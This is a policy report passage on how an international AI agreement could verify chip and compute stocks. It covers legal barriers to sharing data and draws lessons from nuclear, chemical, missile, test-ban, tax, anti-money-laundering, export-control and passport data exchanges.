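**Export controls on technical data.** American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An address or serial number shouldn't count as technology, but chip designs and some details of how a data centre works could, so a Chinese inspector's visit might require a licence. The United States could create a standing exception for treaty inspectors, as its export rules already do for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

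Publishing the designs of monitoring equipment would also help, because American export rules generally don't cover published technology. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open-source devices because both sides can examine them.

Companies may resist data sharing to protect their trade secrets, even if governments agree to it. American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The convention still has no such protocol.

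Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggest reassuring AI companies by collecting very little. Monitoring software on chips could record whether a training run exceeded a limit, or take snapshots of the model's weights, without collecting the training data. Only the limit check shows restraint, because weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

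American officials commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Congress could authorize disclosure in the law that implements the treaty, specifying which types of record officials may share and with whom. The law should also punish officials who misuse the records and compensate companies for leaks. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to adequate secrecy rules. An agreement with the technical body could follow the same model.

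**Classified information.** Governments usually share secrets under security agreements on who may read them and how to store them. A treaty doesn't declassify anything, so a body with both American and Chinese staff would need a security agreement that both countries accept. Each government could create a category of information cleared for the treaty body, so that officials wouldn't need permission to share each satellite image. Article X would also have to change to respect the third-party rule, because a country's laws can't authorize it to release another country's secrets. Drafters could start from the wording of the International Atomic Energy Agency's duty to protect confidential information.

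**Competition law.** AI companies that share information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The alleged agreement consisted largely of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and public replies from leaders of the other companies on the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

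The suit concerns the pace of development, not chip registers or customer records. But if public statements can lead to a lawsuit, company lawyers will be wary of private exchanges about who is renting how much compute. Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for an exemption.

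Even if antitrust officials promised not to prosecute, companies would have limited protection, because private customers could still sue, as these subscribers did. Congress could pass a law protecting companies from both prosecution and private lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI could cover a short list of records, such as signs that a customer is splitting a training run among providers, and exclude prices and product plans.

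Passing the legislation could be difficult, since Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected the AI companies' calls for regulation. Until Congress acts, a government matching service would be safer for companies than exchanging data directly.

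## What nuclear, chemical and arms-control data exchanges achieved

Governments have exchanged records about nuclear and chemical weapons for decades, under conditions that an AI agreement would also face. The parties mistrusted each other, had secrets to protect, and often used the same materials in civilian industry. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the nuclear part of this history. It found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty, but the weaker systems that came before them missed a lot.

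| Regime | What states report | How often | Who checks | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Monthly changes, yearly inventory | International inspectors | About $150 million (2022) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, chemical plants, trade in listed chemicals | Yearly | International inspectors | Roughly €80 million |
| New START (expired) | Long-range missiles, launchers and bombers | Twice a year, plus notices of changes | The other side | No common budget |
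| Test-ban monitoring | Nothing; sensors take readings | Almost continuously | International analysts and any member | $139 million (2025) |

The safeguards cost comes from Baker, and the test-ban cost from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Neither sum is large by the AI industry's standards, since $150 million would have bought about 4,800 H100s in 2025.

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and every facility that holds any, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Plant operators keep the accounts, and the state sends them to the IAEA. Exporting and importing states both report transfers, so the agency can compare their reports. The proposed balance for chips uses the same calculation as these nuclear accounts.

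IAEA inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though critics say a bomb could need only an eighth to half as much. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting such a loss. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

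Inspectors measure many containers roughly to detect whether someone has emptied a few of them. They also measure a random sample precisely to detect whether someone has taken a little from each container. Cameras and tamper-evident seals save them from recounting material that nobody has touched.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It reached a conclusion about 175 of 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had old agreements meant for countries with very little nuclear material. These agreements restrict inspections so much that the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about those 15 states.

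Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead. Iraq came close to having a weapon while inspectors visited regularly. Its secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones it had declared, and other governments learned how far it had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same type of agreement.

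Negotiators knew they were leaving this gap. They assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites, that few countries could master every step of making nuclear fuel, and that governments would never accept inspectors who could go almost anywhere. An AI agreement that checked only declared data centres would have the same gap.

After the Iraqi failure, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, completed in 1997. States that accept it also declare mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take samples anywhere in the country. A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles of processed uranium, and such samples revealed undeclared nuclear activity at three sites in Iran.

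The protocol is voluntary, and many states haven't accepted it. Checks under it are also slow. In its report for 2021, the agency was still checking for undeclared material or activities in 60 of the 132 states with both a protocol and a full safeguards agreement.

Inspectors also need to know where to take samples. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. Its routine procedures were not the main reason for the search in any of the four.

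The inspectors still provided evidence that other governments were more likely to believe than the intelligence agencies' claims. Early inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed a different purpose. Even a false declaration can help investigators by giving them details to check.

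The IAEA has a good record of protecting secrets. States escort its inspectors, and a 1998 IAEA history quoted by Baker reported no substantiated leak since 1970. But confidentiality can't protect a site that other governments already know about. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, including some that Iran had declared. The attackers probably learned little from the declarations, since their intelligence agencies had watched the sites for years, but other states may still hesitate to declare their own sites.

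The attacks also interrupted the inspections. That November, the IAEA had returned to many undamaged sites but was still seeking access to the damaged ones and to Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). In July, the agency had reminded Iran that it aims to detect within one month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb (IAEA, 2025).

### Chemical weapons and private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for privately owned data centres, because its inspectors visit working commercial plants. It has 193 members, according to VERTIC (2025), a group that studies how to verify treaties. Companies that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals report every year to their own government, which then reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Plants that handle the riskier chemicals have lower reporting thresholds and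 can get as little as two days' notice of an inspection, while most others get five.

The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, compared with the usual 241. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so inspectors would visit the average plant once every 25 years. This light schedule has helped make the system acceptable to industry. It would be far too slow for data centres under the draft AI treaty, because a few thousand chips could exceed the treaty's training limit within days.

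Exporters and importers both report their trade in the listed chemicals, but their figures often differ, usually for innocent reasons. For example, countries may count mixtures differently, or a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January. Yearly totals of chips would have the same problem, and matching chips by serial number would help to avoid it.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under international supervision.

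The Chemical Weapons Convention was much less successful with Syria, which joined in 2013 and left a great deal out of its declaration. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but progress came only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors visit sites and take samples, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. Syria had declared 26 sites, and inspectors now have information that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to Particle.news' *OPCW Intensifies Syria Inspections as New Authorities Cooperate on Chemical Weapons Elimination*.

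Under the convention, a member with suspicions like these can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 28 years, even after Britain accused Russia of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW (2025) notes that its own staff cannot start an investigation.

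No government has tried this inspection procedure, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused may retaliate with a request of its own. The draft AI treaty's version would be even harder to use because it requires both American and Chinese consent.

### Missiles

The United States and Russia took a different approach with New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. They inspected each other, without an international agency, and neither had to accuse the other of anything to get a visit. The treaty provided for 18 inspections a year and a full exchange of data every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

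Under New START, the United States and Russia each listed their missiles, launchers and bombers by type and location, and used unique identifiers to track individual weapons. Each also notified the other of changes, such as moving or destroying a missile. buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports more than 25,000 notifications over ten years, or about seven a day, and over 300 inspections.

At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its front end but put a soft cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors in a data centre would need similar arrangements to count chips without learning how the owner had connected them.

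Treaties before New START provided for constant monitoring at three missile assembly plants. About 30 foreign monitors lived beside each plant and checked everything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile. New START dropped this monitoring because it was expensive and not very useful. It might be more worthwhile at the few plants that package AI chips, but the monitors would have to search for much smaller objects.

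Baker reports only one American or Russian accusation of serious, secret cheating under the three missile treaties with extensive inspections. About five years after Russia began developing an intermediate-range missile, which one of the treaties banned, the United States accused it of cheating. Baker credits the discovery mainly to satellites and other remote monitoring. Five years after the accusation, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The United States had therefore noticed before they gave Russia a large advantage, but it couldn't make Russia give them up, and it left the treaty.

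New START's data exchange broke down before the treaty ended. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023, demanding among other things that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's main limits. The United States then stopped sharing its data.

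According to *After New START* (2026), US officials still reported that Russia was within the limits until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Satellites can count silos and submarines but are much worse at counting the warheads inside a missile, so the United States must have become less sure of Russia's warhead count over time.

Around the expiry date, the two governments discussed observing the limits informally. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that the news report of these talks didn't say whether verification would continue. A separate 1988 agreement requires each side to announce long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep doing so. For most other information, each country now depends on its own satellites and spies.

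### Listening for nuclear tests

Test-ban monitoring relies on measurements rather than declarations. Its stations detect shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna receives the readings almost immediately and makes the raw data and its analysis available to all 187 countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

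The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, haven't done so. Governments built its monitoring network anyway. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations had passed technical certification, including one in China that passed that year.

Countries can share these data freely because a seismometer reveals very little about its host's secrets. The data also have other uses, and 22 countries have agreements to receive them for tsunami warnings. An AI treaty body couldn't share customer records this freely, but it could share its satellite images with every member.

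Members also need people who can interpret the data. Since 2022 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has helped 17 countries set up or revive centres to do this. Funding is another weakness. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier, and it froze its budget for 2026.

The CTBTO (2026) reports that its network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It can miss smaller explosions or provide only inconclusive evidence of them.

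Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO first replied that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, then added eleven days later that they had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). The events were far below the 500-tonne level, so the CTBTO couldn't determine their cause from its own data (CTBTO, 2026).

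Other evidence didn't settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* neither supported nor disproved the accusation, which China called groundless. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026), "We can't really confirm or deny whether a nuclear test took place."

An early visit to the site might have provided an answer, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Even then, 30 of the 51 council members would have to approve. Searches for hidden data centres would produce similar disputes about sites too small to identify by satellite, and an AI agreement without inspection rights could not resolve them.

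### How far the comparison with AI goes

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties, provided that governments develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited monitoring system early, with rules that let it expand. The remaining foreseeable problems would then be no harder than those that nuclear treaties overcame. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team and considered only AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips.

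The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure, but this is limited evidence that they work, because few states have tried to cheat them. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while under the Additional Protocol. Inspections may have deterred the other states, or most of them may not have wanted a bomb.

Much of that record also comes from countries that matter less for AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA applies safeguards only to selected facilities in the five officially recognised nuclear powers. Two of these, the United States and China, are the leading AI powers, so they would need the most thorough inspections under an AI treaty. The missile treaties are better evidence that leading rivals can accept such inspections, though the Soviet Union refused them in the first agreements because it feared espionage.

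The nuclear powers offered some of their civilian plants for IAEA inspection during the negotiations. Other countries had worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, and the offer reportedly did a lot to reassure them. The United States could make a similar offer by accepting the same location checks on chips at home that Congress wants for chips abroad.

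There are far more AI chips than nuclear facilities, but random sampling makes inspection manageable if inspectors only need to detect large violations. If 10,000 H100s were missing from a world stock of 20.2 million, the estimate for the end of 2025, inspectors would have to check about 4,700 chips for a 90% chance of noticing. The IAEA checked 25,000 seals in 2019. For the same chance of noticing 100 missing H100s, however, inspectors would have to check about 465,000 chips, almost three times as many items as Baker estimates the IAEA examines in a year.

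**Cost to business.** Data centres are in constant commercial use, and a full inventory could interrupt them. Nuclear operators accept such interruptions, and inspectors can visit power reactors when they shut down for refuelling every year or two, but data centres have no such regular pause. Baker estimates that chip inspections would cost about 0.006% of the world's economic output in lost work, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. He deliberately exaggerates the importance of chips to the economy, but he also assumes that a violation needs at least 10,000 of them. Finding groups of 100 chips under a treaty would require many more checks and cause more disruption.

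The strongest reason for optimism about tracking chips is that few factories make them. Uranium, by contrast, comes from many countries, and full safeguards agreements don't require accounts from the mines. For chips, Baker proposes instruments on the production machines, checks on what the factories buy, and monitors at the exits. A factory that secretly made extra chips would have to evade all three.

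Uranium processing can leave particles that inspectors find after the equipment has gone, but AI chips give off no distinctive radiation, and a data centre's heat and power use stop when someone removes the chips. The Indonesian police who found empty racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary had no similar residue they could test to identify the missing chips. Chip inspectors would therefore have to arrive sooner than nuclear inspectors, or rely more on sales records and witnesses.

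**Obsolescence.** A chip loses much of its commercial value within a few years, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for thousands. Baker suggests that owners could keep old chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete, which might be simpler than destroying them under supervision. But if the computing needed for a given model keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a "significant quantity" set at 10,000 H100s today would need to drop to about 370 in three years. The IAEA has never had to lower its own significant quantities nearly that fast.

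Another objection comes from *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, while nobody has a comparable way to detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm. This is a serious problem for a treaty that limits model capabilities, but less so for one that limits chips or computing power, because inspectors can count chips and repeat parts of a training run.

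Baker's advice to start with a limited system also fits the history. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared facilities, and started looking seriously for secret ones only after Iraq. Changes that needed each country's ratification took years longer than those the agency could adopt by majority vote. AI is developing too quickly for such delays, so even a modest first agreement should let its technical body adjust limits and inspection methods without new ratification.

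## What tax, financial, export-control and passport data exchanges achieved

Most records about AI chips and models would come from private companies, and governments already exchange company records on a far larger scale than they ever did for arms control. In 2024 tax authorities sent one another details of more than 171 million bank and investment accounts, worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the rules for this exchange, the Common Reporting Standard, in 2014.

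### Bank accounts

Under earlier agreements, a tax authority could ask a tax haven about one of its residents but usually needed solid evidence of wrongdoing first. The Common Reporting Standard makes the exchange automatic. Suppose a woman who lives in Denmark opens an account on the Isle of Man:

1. The bank asks where she lives for tax purposes and records her name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number.
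2. After the end of the year, the bank tells the Isle of Man's tax authority her balance and what she received in interest, dividends and sales of investments.
3. In September, that authority sends Denmark a file in a standard format, over a network that all the participating countries use.
4. Denmark matches the file to its own list of taxpayers and compares it with her tax return.

If a company owns the account and mainly holds investments, the bank also has to report who controls the company.

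A new member only has to build one connection to exchange data with every partner, but changing the data format takes years. The OECD revised the standard in 2023, and the first exchanges under the new version are due in 2027, though slower countries have until 2030. About a third plan to use the extra time, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025).

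Reviewers check a country's data safeguards before it receives any data, and again afterwards. Curaçao has suspended its exchanges while it reviews its safeguards. Some countries, typically those without an income tax, send data but receive none.

The exchange also continued among the other members after losing a major one, Russia, which sent data to 69 partners in 2021 but for which the OECD has no figures since. New START's exchange had only two parties, so it ended when their relations broke down. China sent data to 52 partners in 2018 and 81 in 2025, which shows that it will routinely let companies' records leave the country under an agreement it has joined.

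### What the exchange changed

The best evidence that the standard works comes from Denmark, where researchers could compare foreign banks' reports with tax records. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap, mostly because people brought their money home. In *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* (Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation), the same researchers warn that countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. Other research supports this, finding that deposits in tax havens fell twice as much when the country receiving the data had a highly digitised tax office as when it relied on paper returns.

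*Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that deposits in tax havens fell by 11.9% compared with deposits elsewhere once the havens passed laws to implement the standard. According to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026), total offshore wealth has not fallen, but tax authorities can now see much more of it. Even so, the wealth that tax havens report is about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold.

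Much of the missing wealth probably belongs to companies. In data from 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3% of reported accounts but 48% of the money. Tax authorities that shared figures could link 82–96% of the accounts individuals held directly to a taxpayer. Denmark and Britain could identify the true owners of only 60% of companies that mainly hold investments.

Leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man show how owners stay hidden. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) found that in 2018 the bank had no duty to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. The duty fell on investment advisers, trust managers and similar firms, some of which the clients themselves may have controlled.

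The bank was responsible for the other 19%, but its reports covered only half of that, or less than a tenth of the wealth. Another 32% went unreported because of gaps in the rules, such as an exemption for companies' older accounts below $250,000. The remaining 18% seemed reportable but apparently wasn't reported, though the bank may have had information that the leak didn't include. Nearly all accounts people held in their own names were reported.

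Clients also acted before the deadlines. Companies with owners in participating countries were about 10% more likely than others to close their accounts after an agreement was announced. Individuals at risk of being reported were about 3% more likely to close theirs in the three months before a reporting period began. A chip owner could similarly move chips before a declaration date, which is a good reason to record movements as well as year-end stocks.

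Other countries' officials regularly review how each member applies the standard. Their reviews of 118 legal systems produced 966 recommendations, and governments have dealt with 735 of them, according to the OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). The reviewers found 97% of the legal systems fully or largely adequate, but rated only 63% of the 108 countries they assessed in practice "On Track". The Bahamas, for example, received the highest rating for its laws but the lowest for enforcing them.

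The Isle of Man has the top rating in every category. Most of the ratings date from 2022, so the island may have improved since the leak. But most of the gaps at the bank were legal under the standard, and a review of compliance with the standard won't penalise a country for gaps in the standard itself. An AI regime would also need someone to test the results, for example by buying chips through a front company and checking whether they appear in the register.

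### The United States outside the standard

The United States started the move to automatic exchange but never joined the common system that followed. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American clients. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments from the United States. Few banks could afford that, and by 2022 the United States had agreements covering 113 countries. Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents, which led to the common system, called the Common Reporting Standard.

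The United States promises in many of its agreements to work towards equal reporting in return. The Tax Adviser noted in 2016 that Congress had not passed the necessary legislation, and in late 2025 the OECD still described equal exchange only as a commitment. Noked, in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, calls the American approach one-sided and adds that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government, considered whether the country should join the common standard but did not recommend it.

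Some of the money moved to the United States, which had not joined the reporting system. Casi and colleagues found that deposits there from residents of the EU and other OECD countries rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, compared with deposits in other countries that aren't tax havens. They could not tell how much of this money was hidden from tax authorities, but the increase coincided with the start of reporting elsewhere.

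The separate system has not given the United States better data either. The US tax service had trouble matching foreign banks' reports to taxpayers because taxpayer numbers were missing or wrong, according to GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019). The tax service has since extended its relief for banks that lack these numbers through 2027, the accounting firm EY (2026) reports.

The US government said in 2025 that it intended to join a similar exchange for crypto-assets by 2029, according to Forbes' *Offshore Crypto* (2025). But in June 2026 the OECD found that the United States had regressed on company ownership information, partly because a rule had exempted American companies from disclosing their owners, the accounting firm Eide Bailly reports.

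FATCA is both an encouraging precedent and a warning for the Chip Security Act. Within a decade, this one-sided American law led to an international standard with more than 100 members, including China. But the United States, which had the most leverage, got the information it wanted and had little reason to share its own records. A chip register without American records would miss most of the world's AI computing power.

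### Suspicious payments

Nearly every country has a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments. The Egmont Group, which connects these units, grew from 151 members to 182 in a decade, according to its *Annual Report 2024 2025* (2026). It reached 186 in July 2026, when units from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda joined, according to Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency.

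For example, a Canadian bank might report to Canada's financial intelligence unit that a small firm received several large payments and sent the money to Malaysia the same day. The Canadian unit would then send a question to Malaysia's unit over the Egmont Secure Web, a private network for members. The Malaysian analysts would search their own reports and any bank, company or police records that their law lets them use, then reply with what they found and how Canada may use it.

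Canada normally needs Malaysia's consent before passing the answer to the police, and usually can't use it in court. To use the bank records as evidence, prosecutors have to send a formal legal request, which can take months. This division would suit questions about AI models, because an investigator could quickly learn which developer to ask about, then obtain evidence for a trial more slowly, under stricter rules.

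New units must meet the Egmont Group's membership criteria before they can join. The group's *2026 Egmont WG RG Meetings Arusha Tanzania Chairs Statement* (2026) reports that reviewers at a meeting in Tanzania that year considered four applications and found that three met every requirement, while the fourth needed another check. The group can also suspend members, as it did with Nigeria's unit in 2017 over the unit's lack of independence and its handling of confidential information. It readmitted the unit the next year, after Nigeria passed a law making it independent.

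Information exchange among Egmont Group members still depends heavily on someone knowing whom to ask. The group's next strategic plan could require members to share information more systematically, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

### Peer pressure and its costs

The Egmont Group can exclude a unit but has little power over a country's banks. The pressure on banks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989. The FATF writes the international rules against money laundering, including the know-your-customer rules that inspired similar proposals for cloud companies. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 countries and territories.

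Teams of foreign officials visit each country and judge both its laws and their results. A country that does badly usually gets time to improve. If it doesn't, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) may put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a "black list", and the FATF asks governments to take protective measures against them.

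The grey list carries no formal sanctions. It works because foreign banks become warier of customers in a listed country and may drop them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This is a very large effect, and some of it may reflect other problems that listed countries had at the time, but even a much smaller effect would concern a finance minister.

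Pressure from the FATF has changed laws more than results. The FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but only 9% were effective at finding out who really owned companies. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Such a low share is hard to call a success, though the estimate is old and doesn't measure how much laundering the rules prevented.

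Poor countries bear more of the burden. They have to train bank supervisors and set up intelligence units, often for small financial sectors that handle little of the world's laundered money. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial centres, and said it would normally leave the least developed countries off the list unless they posed a significant risk.

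Rich countries can fail to meet standards with fewer consequences. The FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for company ownership rules in 2016 but never put it on the grey list. It raised the rating in 2024 because of a US law, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from that law a year later. An AI regime that listed Malaysia for weak records while overlooking gaps in Texas would have trouble keeping Malaysia's cooperation.

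### Exports and refusals

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers trade in goods much closer to AI chips. Its 42 members coordinate export controls on weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They agree on common lists of controlled goods and tell each other about certain sales to non-members:

| Event | What members report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell an ordinary dual-use item | Refusals combined in one report | Twice a year |
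| Refusal to sell a sensitive item | Each refusal | Within 60 days |
| Sale of a sensitive item | Combined figures | Twice a year |
| Sale of an item after another member refused an essentially identical deal in the past three years | Each approval | Within 60 days |
| Delivery of major weapons | Type, quantity and recipient | Twice a year |

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep these reports confidential. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to approve the sale of a sensitive machine to a company in a non-member state. Japan learns of the refusal within 60 days and can take it into account if the company then tries a Japanese supplier. Japan may still approve the sale, as long as it tells the other members within 60 days of doing so. During the Cold War, members of Wassenaar's predecessor could block one another's exports to communist countries. Wassenaar members have no such veto, so the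 only pressure on Japan is the embarrassment of having to report the sale.

Export agencies could share refusals of AI chip exports in the same way, which would stop a smuggler from trying one country after another with the same front company. Wassenaar's duties don't cover the American controls on advanced AI chips, because the members never agreed to add them to the common lists. Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and China are also outside the arrangement, so even a perfect exchange among the members would miss much of the route that Nvidia's chips take.

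The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can block a change to its export-control lists. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the members have struggled to agree on controls for new technologies.

Smaller groups have therefore acted outside the arrangement. In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding, which they never published, on limiting exports of chipmaking machines to China. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls later that year. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and other items. It exempted many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules, so any country could see how to qualify, and no single member of the arrangement could stop the others from taking part.

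Agreements like these work quickly among allies that already want the same thing. They also weaken the common control lists, since exporters have to follow national rules that differ in detail, and they leave out countries that goods might pass through. For AI chips, a small group could start sharing export licence refusals almost immediately, but the exchange would be useful only if Taiwan and the main resale countries joined.

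### Passport signatures

A border officer in Canada can check that Malaysia issued a passport without asking Malaysia about the traveller. Electronic passports have a chip containing the holder's details and photograph, and the issuing state signs these data digitally. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the common format and runs the Public Key Directory, through which states share what they need to check one another's signatures. When a Malaysian traveller arrives in Toronto, the check works in five steps:

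1. The officer's reader scans the printed page, uses it to unlock the chip, and reads the data and signature.
2. The reader computes hashes of the data and compares them with the signed hashes. A changed photograph would give a different hash.
3. It uses the public key of the Malaysian passport office that signed the hashes to check the signature.
4. It checks that Malaysia's national certification authority approved that key.
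5. It consults Malaysia's list of cancelled keys.

The fourth step works only if Canada has a genuine copy of Malaysia's national key. States traditionally exchanged these keys through diplomats. Now a state can also publish a signed "master list" of the foreign keys it has verified, and other states can decide whether to rely on it. The directory distributes these lists, along with the signing keys of individual passport offices and lists of cancelled keys.

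To limit the damage from a stolen key, the international standard recommends that passport offices replace each signing key after about three months at most. The certificate needed to check old signatures stays valid for as long as the passports do. States must issue a list of cancelled keys at least every 90 days, and sooner after a theft.

The directory holds no personal data, which makes it easy to share. But a valid signature proves only that Malaysia signed the data, not that the traveller gave Malaysia a true name, and a criminal could copy the signed data onto another chip. Many passports guard against copying with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A passport reader can check that the chip holds the key.

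Officers also need software to verify passport signatures. In February 2018, more than a decade after the United States began requiring electronic passports from many visitors, two American senators complained that US border officers could read the passport chips but didn't have this software. Signatures on AI models could fail in the same way if hosting companies never check them.

### What carries over to chips and models

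A common format is the easiest feature to copy. Every chip entry could have the same fields, and every state could send its entries over one network. But the tax standard's seven-year revision timetable would be much too slow, because chip companies release new products every year or so. An AI regime would have to update its lists of chip types and conversion factors about every month.

The Isle of Man leak helps to show who should report. Investment firms had taken over the bank's duty to report, and Parrinello wants banks to report every account they maintain, whichever firm manages it. A reseller of AI chips such as Megaspeed is in a similar position to those investment firms. It may know who uses the chips, but it also has the most to lose from disclosing it. This is another reason to match factory, customs and data-centre records instead of relying on what the reseller says.

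Reciprocity will be harder to copy for AI chips because some countries would probably get little useful data in return. In 2024 developing countries sent tax data on 21 million accounts and received data on 53 million, worth about six times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). Even a poor country could therefore gain from joining, if it had the staff and computers to meet the standard. With AI chips, a country such as Malaysia would send a lot of data about foreign companies' chips and customers but probably receive little about its own companies abroad. It would need another reason to take part, such as easier access to advanced chips or help in paying for the system.

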